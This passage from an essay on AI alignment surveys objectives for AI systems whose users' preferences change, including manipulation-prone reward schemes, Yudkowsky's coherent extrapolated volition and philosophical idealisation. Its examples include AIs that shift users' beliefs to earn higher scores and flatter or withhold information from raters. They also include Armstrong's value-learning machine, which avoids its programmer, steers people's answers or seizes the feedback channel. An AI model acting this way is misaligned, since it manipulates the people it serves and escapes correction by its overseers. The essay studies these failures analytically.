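Judging each moment by the preferences held at that moment sounds respectful, but it can override a person who never changes her mind about what the AI should do. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI can leave someone alone or influence her, with these scores:

| Her state of mind | Score for leaving her alone | Score for influencing her |
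|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In both states of mind, she would rather the AI left her alone. Leaving her alone for all three steps would score 15. But influencing her twice and leaving her alone on the last step scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the AI influences her.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem helps to show what has gone wrong. It doesn't fix the zero point of a utility function, so we can subtract 20 from both scores in the second row without changing what they represent, which makes the rows identical. By the theorem's standards, the woman's preferences about the AI haven't changed. The AI has only moved her to a state in which she scores everything higher.

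The extra 20 points would be a real benefit if the marks measured how happy she is. They might, but that is an assumption, and it is odd that neither version of her wants the benefit. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect her wishes where both versions of her agree.

A defender of scoring in the moment might also say that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored it below −100. A score of −1,000 would protect him for 11 steps. But then the converted Bob could raise his own scores to ensure his conversion, and the original Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the adjustments would never end.

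### Serving the preferences a person starts with

In this model, the fixed-core proposal tells the AI to maximise the total

R_θ₀(first step) + R_θ₀(second step) + … + R_θ₀(last step)

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. If Bob starts out opposed to conspiracy theories, the AI leaves him alone. Making him easier to please gains it nothing, since his later opinions don't count. This is the best argument for a fixed target, and for Bob it works.

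It works less well if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences. The AI then keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest in them, the AI brings him back, even though he now objects. This is lock-in, where the AI preserves one set of preferences against later changes the person might have welcomed. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, although he might have come to question them by himself.

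An AI can also cause lock-in by keeping people away from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. At first the person enjoys only serving the finished soup, but doing any job makes her like it more. If she put a single onion in a pot, she would like that job as much as serving. A robot that acts on her original preferences therefore has a reason to keep her away from the pot, and so from finding out that she would like adding onions, even when adding one would improve their score.

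Recording people's preferences again from time to time might not prevent lock-in. If the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

Serving the initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that they survive. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life, stop wanting it, and score each step of it at −10. An AI that serves Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry anyway and keeps pushing after he has begun to hate it.

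In a second example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two units, as he first wanted. His score has risen from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new, more anxious one.

One could fairly object that the designer misread these men. The water drinker presumably also prefers not to be frightened, and a full account of his original preferences would have included that, but the model gives people no direct way to score a change in their own cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues list this among the model's limitations and suggest letting people express meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A meta-preference might spare the water drinker needless worry, but it would help Derek only if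 he minded becoming unhappy, and the example assumes that he wanted to be a poet regardless. It also wouldn't remove lock-in, since a meta-preference recorded at the start can become outdated like any other preference.

### Looking less far ahead

Influencing Bob benefits the AI only over three steps or more, so an AI that looks just one step ahead would have no reason to do it. Such a short planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence, because the AI can't plan for long enough to carry them out or benefit from them, but it causes others. A news recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which the reader clicks on but which makes her distrust later recommendations. If it planned further ahead, it would take her distrust into account.

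YouTube explored longer planning for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans over months could find that making its users dependent on it serves its objective. A system that considers only the next click can't plan to do this. A designer who changes how far ahead the AI looks may therefore just replace one kind of influence with another.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender chooses only the next video, but its designers score that choice by how long the user keeps watching afterwards. That viewing time also depends on later recommendations, so each choice already takes some of the future into account. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the designers keep retraining the system on its own results, it may end up behaving as if it planned for the long term.

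### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, who starts out opposed to conspiracy theories, and for Derek. Where several policies tie for best, the table shows the one that seems least desirable, as Carroll and colleagues do.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
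|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | It pays to change people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Lock-in, and possibly lasting unhappiness |
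| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | The AI can't aim to improve on how he would have developed, and may still change him for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, provided that the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | The AI may be unable to do anything useful |
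| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | The AI ignores delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may still change him |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Doing nothing may be the only policy allowed |

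Under some simplifying assumptions, several of these resemble methods already in use. A recommender trained on clicks maximises something like real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. This can favour answers that flatter raters or hide information from them, because raters judge an answer only after reading it. Kanwal and Tran add that methods which learn from demonstrations favour the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations. Engineers therefore usually choose which of a person's preferences count, even if they have never thought about the question.

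Carroll and colleagues also show that whichever of these objectives a designer chooses, she can rewrite the problem to have a single, unchanging reward function, as long as that function can take the whole history of events into account. So a fixed goal can in principle allow for changing preferences. But the result doesn't help her choose an objective, and she can't base the choice on the person's preferences, because those preferences conflict with each other.

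Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired.

Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Each person has two possible states of mind, with opposite opinions about what the AI should do, and the AI can move the person from one to the other. Yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. An objective that depends only on the structure and the scores cannot produce both results.

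The model leaves out relevant differences between the cases, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is good for you. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could list everything relevant for an AI that deals with hobbies, politics and much else. Their result also goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's, where the observer didn't know the tea drinker's reward function. Here the designer knows every reward function Diana could have and still doesn't know whether to nudge her.

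People can help friends whose wants change without having a theory of which wants count, and Carroll and colleagues hope AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. But a friend's influence is limited because she can lose an argument or be told to leave.

### Why a rule against harming anyone may forbid almost everything

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective in the table, ParetoUD, to avoid having to choose. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

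EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

where EU_θ is the expected total when R_θ scores every step. The AI may influence someone only if each set of preferences she could have rates the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that can't be improved for any set of preferences without making it worse for another.

Suppose Diana's trainer nudges her once in ten steps. By her tired preferences, this scores 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, while doing nothing scores 100. Her tired preferences therefore rule out even a single nudge, although the AI could hardly do better by her energetic preferences. The original Bob rules out conspiracy theories in the same way, so in both cases doing nothing is the only policy left.

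Adding more possible states of mind can only make the rule stricter, since an objection in any one of them blocks the AI's action. Even preferences that the person would have only if the AI manipulated her can block it. If a short lesson could make Bob resistant to conspiracy theories, the conspiracy theorist he might otherwise become could object to the lesson, and under the rule that objection would be enough to stop the AI from teaching him.

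The rule sometimes permits influence, but not always the kind one would hope for. It allows the AI to frighten the water drinker into aiming for three units, because the result ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences he could have. His increased anxiety doesn't count against frightening him.

It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. A recommender has to put something at the top of the page, and an assistant that refuses to answer a question may still influence the person who asked. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. When the rule allows only inaction, they advise considering whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out Diana's personal trainer, even though she would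 be glad of it as soon as she got off the couch.

### Machines that steer what they learn

Bob's AI changes what he wants, but an AI that is still learning what people want might instead influence what it learns, without changing their preferences. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this problem in machines that start with some uncertainty about their values and learn more from people's answers while they work. Such a machine has to act on its current values in the meantime, including when it asks questions.

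His example is a machine that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and thinks the two equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer first, and it will believe the answer.

If cake is right, each cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing, and the reverse holds if death is right. If the machine doesn't ask, three deaths have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and one cake has an expected value of 0.5, so it kills three people. If it does ask, there is an even chance that it will hear "cake" and bake one, and an even chance that it will hear "death" and kill three. Whether it asks depends on how it scores those outcomes:

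- A badly designed machine scores them by its present, uncertain values. The cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, for an average of 1. This is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.
- A better machine scores each outcome by the values it would have after hearing the answer. The cake is then worth 1 and the deaths 3, for an average of 2, so it asks.

The first machine makes a mistake like that of Omohundro's chess robot, since it judges learning better values by its present values and counts it as a loss. The second machine has a subtler problem. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". Asking will then lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking.

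If cakes were the easier option, the machine would have just as much reason to ask, and might do a great deal to get the answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. A machine that understood people well could question whoever was likely to give the convenient answer, or wait until people were tired. It could also choose its examples. People who would pull a lever to divert a train from several people towards one often refuse to push a man in front of it, so a machine could get either answer by describing one case or the other. At worst, it could threaten people or take over the channel through which it received their answers.

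Armstrong's first remedy is based on a rule from probability. Someone who knows she will be 90% sure of something after reading tomorrow's newspaper should be 90% sure of it now. Likewise, a machine that knows the programmer will say "cake" should already value cake. In general, whatever the machine does, the average confidence it expects to have later in any set of values should equal its confidence now. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. The machine can still learn a lot. If it considers both outcomes equally likely, asking might move its confidence in cake from 50% to either 0 or 100%.

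The rule isn't quite enough. Suppose the machine can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard option, and will find out which is which before acting. If it learns nothing about morality, it will make three of the easy option, with an expected value of 1.5. If it expects a reliable source to tell it that the hard option is right, it expects to make only one, worth 1, so it avoids the source. The source still satisfies the rule, since the news would leave the machine's confidence in cake at 50% on average, with cake as likely to be hard as easy. Armstrong therefore made the rule stricter by requiring the machine's expected confidence to stay the same given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easy.

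With this change, the machine can't gain by avoiding or arranging the answers. But this works only if the machine can't influence the preferences it is learning. *reward function learning the value function*, an introduction to the subject, contrasts a learning process that a machine can influence with looking up what is right on a read-only list. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes the safest kind of process as, roughly, one in which facts settled before the machine acts determine what it will learn. A designer could use a person's preferences on the first day as those facts. The machine would then have no reason to manipulate her answers, but it would be serving her initial preferences, which risks locking them in.

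### When "do what people want" stops giving an answer

Some writers on AI safety argue that the instruction to do what people want loses much of its meaning once a machine can greatly alter their wants. As in Yudkowsky's example, a machine with this goal can succeed by changing people. Its goal stays the same, so the tendency of machines to preserve their goals wouldn't prevent this.

The designer could tell the machine to follow the values people would have had if it hadn't influenced them. This rules out the crudest methods of changing preferences, such as terrifying people or getting them addicted to something, because anyone can recognise the damage they do. But the instruction doesn't identify a single set of values, because upbringing shapes everybody's values and there is no neutral way to bring up a child. A machine that people used every day would also affect how they lived even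 if it tried not to, so it would have to guess what people would value in an imaginary society without it.

If the AI served the values people held just before powerful AI arrived, it would at least have records to study. But those people would have thought very little about the choices that came later, such as whether to alter their children's genes. Averaging people's values over a long period would slow the AI's influence on them but not stop it.

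Optimists reply that a machine intelligent enough to cause this problem would also notice it, and would hold back if it cared about people. Whether it would do so depends on what its designers mean by caring. A machine whose goal is to satisfy whatever people turn out to want can use its intelligence to predict how their wants will change, but has no reason to worry about the result. It would have a reason to hold back if its goal included respect for how people come to want things, but then its designers must already have decided which influences are acceptable.

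The argument is strongest for a machine that can change people's values almost at will. If those values resist influence, the machine has fewer options and the instruction keeps more of its meaning. How much this matters depends partly on how far AI systems can change what people want.

### Evidence that AI changes what people want

It is easier to show that an AI has changed someone's opinion than her values. Suppose a woman talks to an AI and then gives money to a charity for the first time. Perhaps she has always cared about strangers in need and the AI convinced her that this charity helps them, or she has started to care about them. If she then learned that the charity wastes its money, in the first case she would still have her old concern, with her opinion corrected. In the second, she might look for another charity, which she would never have done before talking to the AI.

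The earliest evidence comes from simulations of recommender systems. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose interests shifted with what they saw, and found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement learned to shift those interests. This showed that ordinary training can produce the kind of influence that the theory predicts. But the researchers had written the rules by which the simulated users changed, so the experiment couldn't show how easily real people's interests shift. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still described it as an open question whether recommenders in actual use had learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

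They also pointed to documented cases of clickbait and of language models telling users what they want to hear. One would expect both from systems that maximise clicks or ratings, but neither has to change anyone's values. A chatbot that agrees with everything a man says may gain his approval by leaving his opinions as they were, and the harm may be that nobody challenges them.

Language models can persuade people. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence than a questionnaire answer because it costs the donor money, but it doesn't show whether donors had changed their opinions or values or had just given in to a skilful request. The AI in the study had also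 been told to persuade people, whereas nobody asked Bob's AI to influence him.

Trials of longer use come closer to measuring what people want. In randomised trials with about 3,500 people, reported in late 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly language models sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, people found the relationship-seeking models less appealing, yet became more attached to them and more inclined to seek an AI's company in future. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health.

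The researchers assigned the models at random, so the difference can't simply be that lonely people chose friendlier ones. A designer might also confuse how much people wanted to come back with how much they enjoyed the conversations. A system that learned from the first would have measured an improvement in how well it served them, while one that learned from the second would have measured a decline.

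Wanting an AI's company is much narrower than valuing security or benevolence, and someone may have wanted company all along and only found a new source of it. A trial of whether an AI changes people's values would have to measure those values before people began to use the AI, assign different systems at random, and measure the values again some months after people stopped. It would also need many participants, because answers to questions about values are noisy.

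## Idealised preferences as the fixed target

An AI that serves people's present wants may gain by changing those wants, and one that serves the wants they had on its first day may hold them to wants they have outgrown. Many defenders of a fixed goal therefore target what people would want after suitable reflection. People's everyday wants could then change without changing the AI's goal. If Bob wouldn't want conspiracy theories once he knew the facts, the AI would gain nothing by teaching him to enjoy them.

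### The ideal adviser

Philosophers developed the idea of idealised preferences to explain what makes something good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage wouldn't benefit her. If her good didn't depend on her wants at all, it would be hard to see why she should care about it, a problem Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls alienation. If her good is what she would want with better information, she can be wrong about it and still have a reason to care.

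The philosopher Peter Railton gave a well-known version of this account in 1986. He held that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

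Railton asked what the informed self would want for the actual self because the two have different needs. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one. Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the informed self can't reasonably want the uninformed self to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so what it recommends depends on what it could reliably tell her. An AI could avoid this limit by acting without convincing her first, but she would then have no easy way to check whether it had understood her.

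David Lewis, another American philosopher, put more weight on imagination. In 1989 he proposed that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if people would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. A man wondering whether to have children would have to imagine the sleepless nights as vividly as the first steps, then ask himself whether he wants to want that life. Lewis did not assume that everyone would value the same things.

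This kind of account appeals to AI designers because, as a commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* observes, it sounds like something a computer could approximate. The designer starts with a model of how a person decides, adds true information, lets the model run for longer, and perhaps lets it learn about itself and choose how to change.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

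Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to the whole of humanity in 2004. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B.

To find someone's volition, an AI would build a detailed model of his mind and predict what he would want if he changed in certain ways:

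- **He knows more.** If Fred learned where the diamond was, he would ask for box B.
- **He thinks faster,** which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- **He is more the person he wishes he were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, which Fred believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
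- **He has grown up further together with other people.** Someone who did all his thinking alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from someone who lived and argued with others, so the AI has to model people's influence on one another.

People's wishes about the procedure matter too. If Fred has a desire that he wouldn't want anyone to take into account, the AI should leave it out.

Yudkowsky then described three measures of how unreliable or hard to accept such a prediction can be. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a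 long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. He called all three makeshift and expected to replace them.

The AI next looks for coherence between people, meaning strong agreement among clear and predictable volitions without strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote because Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but if each person's wish counted in proportion to its strength, ten people with wishes of strength 7 (total 70) would outweigh sixty people with opposing wishes of strength 1 (total 60).

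Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

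He had some reasons to expect coherence. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove. Enemies' wishes to harm each other tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. If its extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI shouldn't force an answer, and would instead call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely.

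### A procedure that may replace itself

Yudkowsky meant all this as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure used mainly to work out what procedure people would want instead. They might prefer an improved version, a constitution or no friendly AI at all. This is why he started with humanity's combined volition rather than giving each person a wish. A collective procedure could be used to set up an individual one, but he thought that separate wishes would provide no way to rewrite the rules governing how they interact.

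Two days after writing the main text, he decided that his rules about agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt, so he moved them to a list of optional features that a later society might adopt. He called the essay "already obsolete" and said he might "scrap" the whole idea in 2005, although he also wrote that the text wasn't "too far from the mark".

The essay doesn't fully settle whether the AI would work out humanity's volition once or keep updating it. Yudkowsky accepted that the volition could change, and wanted the AI to leave options open where it couldn't predict people's decisions. As people grew wiser, their actual votes would gradually take over. This suggests continual updating, but whatever replaced the starting procedure might work differently. He guessed that it would include a bill of rights, which might bind people permanently, even if they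 later changed their minds.

Updating the record could bring back the AI's incentive to influence people, since the AI may have influenced the decisions it learns from. A record made on the first day avoids that, but the AI may then misjudge what people would have thought of events nobody foresaw.

### Whether one adviser could compare every life

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the philosophical account is unworkable. To say which life would be best for a woman, an adviser has to know what each of her possible lives would be like for her. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, explains why this is hard.

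Suppose someone must choose between life as a nun and life as a racing driver. An adviser who only reads descriptions of these lives may miss what a person can learn only by living them. If the adviser lives as a driver and then as a nun, she enters the convent with memories of racing, which makes it a different life from the one she was supposed to judge. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she may then judge the two lives differently at different stages, and someone would have to decide which judgement to accept.

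Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper worry that the limits such an account removes are part of what enables people to value things as they do. A woman may treasure her marriage partly because she has only one life and gave up other possibilities for it. An adviser who remembers a thousand marriages might be unable to value any of them that way.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises the same hope of surveying all of one's possible lives from above. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the difficulty with the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but each of these lives would develop some of her sensibilities and stifle others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable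 that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either.

Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to care what such an adviser wanted. Someone who lacks empathy may be unmoved by the advice of a more empathetic version of himself. In Norlin's comparison, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants him to.

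Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is difficult to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything about a person's options, and might not apply to one who knew only as much as the person herself was capable of knowing. Gwern objects to the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake, since no way of making decisions could meet that standard. He cites a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, who proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as people do with flavours of ice cream. One of Gwern's readers suggested that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, neither life is better for her, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

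These replies work well for a designer, who needs useful advice more than a definition of the good. An adviser who can't rank the nun's life against the driver's can still warn a woman against marrying the wrong man. But an adviser with limited knowledge can learn only some things, so the designer has to choose what the adviser learns, in what order, and when to stop.

### Two books read in different orders

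Suppose a woman is deciding how to split her spare money between strangers in need and her family. She starts out thinking that strangers should get 50%. One book argues for 80% because strangers' lives matter as much as anyone's. Another argues for 20% because loyalty to particular people makes a life worth living.

She takes a book seriously only if its conclusion is within 40 percentage points of her own view. When she does, she moves halfway towards it.

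| Book she reads first | At the start | After the first book | After the second book | After rereading both many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one arguing for 80% | 50% | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| The one arguing for 20% | 50% | 35% | 35% | About 20% |

If she begins with the book about strangers, she moves to 65%. The book about loyalty is now 45 points away, so she finds it unreasonable and stays where she is. Each time she rereads the first book, she moves closer to 80%. If she begins with the book about loyalty, she moves towards its view instead and rejects the book about strangers. Either way, she has read both books and reached a view that more rereading won't change. She will also approve of how she reached it, since the book she rejected seems bad to her.

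Her answer would still depend on reading order if she were more open-minded. Suppose she takes seriously anything within 50 points of her view and keeps alternating between the books. She ends up swinging between about 60% after the book on strangers and 40% after the book on loyalty, so her answer now depends on which book she read last instead of which she read first.

A designer could tell the AI to average the two conclusions, which gives 50% in either order, but this assumes the books deserve equal weight. If the library also contains a near copy of the book on strangers, the average rises to 60%. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide which books make separate arguments and how good each argument is.

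Yudkowsky knew that the starting point might matter. He wrote that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard, and he was content with this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That may be fair if the results are about equally good, but the woman's strangers might not think that 20% and 80% are.

Nobody knows how often real people's reflection depends on order in this way. The evidence that people seldom change their opinions permanently doesn't settle the question, because ordinary adults don't spend centuries reading everything relevant. An idealised person would meet far more arguments than anyone has, giving her more opportunities both to correct her mistakes and to reach unusual conclusions.

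Deciding what counts as information is difficult too. Suppose a beautifully written memoir contains no false statements and persuades most of its readers to leave their families. A woman who hasn't read it may regard it as a kind of manipulation, but if she reads it, she will probably think it opened her eyes. The facts in the book are the same either way, so the AI can't use them to decide whether her imagined education should include it.

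Some philosophers sympathetic to idealisation have a further doubt. A fully informed version of the woman would need a memory far larger than any human brain's, and might want things that she can't begin to understand. She could reasonably wonder whether this being had discovered something important or had stopped being a guide to her values. Yudkowsky's measure of distance would limit how far the AI trusts such a being, but then its advice depends on where the designer sets the limit.

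### Acting on partial agreement

Defenders can reply that an AI doesn't need complete convergence. However the woman does her reading, she ends up wanting at least 20% of the money to go to strangers and at least 20% to her family. An AI could pay out those shares and hold back the other 60% until she decides. Similarly, very different idealised versions of a person might all reject a life spent torturing animals or eating bricks, and a designer could rely on that agreement.

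This fits Yudkowsky's wish for the AI to leave options open, and it is probably the best answer to order-dependence. But waiting can favour one self over the other. If the strangers are hungry now and her family is comfortable, holding back the disputed money harms the strangers more, so her 80% self would object much more strongly than her 20% self. And when an AI has to choose between two options, such as which of two patients gets a kidney, there may be no choice that both selves accept.

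Disagreement between people may be easier to handle than disagreement within one person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that discussions of AI risk can lead people to distrust even the values other humans would hold on reflection. He imagines a group of law-abiding, friendly people who mainly want to spend their own money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but liberal societies have long experience of letting people do what they like with their own property. An AI that served such a society could respect these boundaries without finding a single volition for everyone.

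Carlsmith accepts that boundaries leave some questions open. People still have to agree on who owns what, how much to tax the rich, and when to interfere with what happens inside someone's home. Yudkowsky was also reluctant to build a rule of separate spheres into the starting procedure. One reason was that a six-month-old baby doesn't yet want to become an adult, so an AI that followed the baby's own volition might develop the baby into something quite unlike a person.

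Yudkowsky admitted that following idealised preferences has dangers. If 80% of people were still selfish after reflection, they could vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prohibit this in advance because he thought programmers who adjusted the procedure until they liked its results would be taking over the world. At most, he would let a "Last Judge" approve or reject the predicted outcome.

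A person could also avoid the problem by endorsing one procedure. The woman might ask to hear the case for strangers first, because she has always neglected them, and agree to accept whatever she then concludes. This gives the AI a definite target. But if she knows that this order leads to 80% and the other to 20%, she is more or less choosing 80%, and the reflection adds little.

A woman who is already devoted to her family has something to lose by trusting reflection, because an arbitrary move to 80% would be a bad result by her present standards. Someone who has no idea what she wants could reasonably trust it. If all good procedures lead to the same answer, she gains by following one, and if they don't, no answer is correct and she has lost nothing.

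### Choosing a procedure without assuming its result

The obvious way to choose a procedure impartially is to use only facts and logic. That would correct Fred's mistake about the diamond and Lonnie's about the milk, because both men know what they want and are wrong about how to get it. It wouldn't settle how the woman should weigh strangers against family, since she has already read both books.

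She could use her own present views about how to reflect, but these may conflict, just as her views about money do. For example, she might want to be consistent and also want to keep convictions she can't reconcile. It is also unclear why her views about method should take priority over her other values. If her preferred method led her to conclude that she should abandon her children, she would have good reason to question the method.

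Asking what procedure a person would choose after reflection is circular, because the AI must already know how she would reflect. Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with a made-up word, noting that a person can't ask what definition of "flongy" she would choose if she were flongier. He suggested starting with improvements that don't depend on a disputed ideal, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The improved person could then say what wisdom is, and the AI could work out what a wiser version of her would say, and so on.

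This makes the procedure feasible, but its steps may still lead to different results. The reader who settled on 80% and the one who settled on 20% would each describe wisdom in a way that favoured her own view and approve of the next step.

The philosopher David Enoch questioned why anyone should idealise preferences at all. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes his example of a watch. People maintain a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever it showed were the right time, there would be no reason to change the battery. Likewise, if a person's wants determine what is good for her, it isn't obvious why those wants need correcting first.

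A designer can answer that people often want correction. Fred, for example, would be disappointed to open an empty box and would say so. This justifies improvements that a person already welcomes or would accept as soon as someone explained them. It gives less support to the medium and long distances, where the person's present self might never accept the result.

So choosing a procedure requires some values, but how much this matters depends on the procedure. Both versions of the woman want accurate information about how much food a donation buys, so a designer who corrects her mistakes about it isn't taking sides. Lewis's demand for vivid imagination is more controversial. The version who favours strangers may say that nobody understands hunger without picturing it clearly, while the one who favours her family may reply that such pictures make quieter loyalties easy to overlook. A designer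 can't decide how vividly she should imagine each without an opinion on how much strangers matter compared with family, which is what the procedure was supposed to find out.

A designer could test how much such choices matter by running several reasonable procedures and comparing the results. If the results agree, it matters little which procedure the AI uses, but if they disagree, a designer who picks one is choosing part of the AI's goal, as with the "privileged reward" in Carroll and colleagues' table. Yudkowsky thought that programmers whose first procedure failed might fairly try another, but should stop after about three, and that going through sixteen to find a result they liked would be "gerrymandering".

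## Designs that allow the target to change

Some designers expect an AI's target to change while the AI is in use. They don't need to find preferences that will last, but they must decide what may change the target and who controls the change.

### Weighing present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from a decision of his own. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he valued. He argues that a person in this position should treat her past, present and future selves as a group, and choose whatever has the highest expected utility for the group. For each way things might turn out, the group's utility is a weighted average:

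U(group) = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of her successive selves, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. She averages their utilities because a later self could complain if she ignored its values. She doesn't need to average their beliefs, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true and so none of them can complain if she relies on the best evidence she has now.

One of his examples is Aneri, who has offers from the police and from a local council that needs a conservation officer. The council job suits her better at present because police officers have little freedom to direct their own work. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. With invented numbers:

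| Job | Her present values | Her later values in that job | Average with equal weights | Average with 10% on present values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Police officer | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8.4 |

Aneri should choose conservation if her present and future values get equal weight, but she should join the police if her present values get only 10%. The decision reverses when her present values get a sixth of the weight, and one can defend weights on either side. Equal weights give Aneri as much say when she makes the choice as when she lives with it. But if every year counts equally, and nine of the next ten years come after her values have changed, her present values should get 10%.

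The rule does well in a case where relying on a person's later approval alone fails. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one. Her later selves are therefore about equally satisfied either way, so her present values, which favour waiting, determine the choice as long as the rule gives them any weight.

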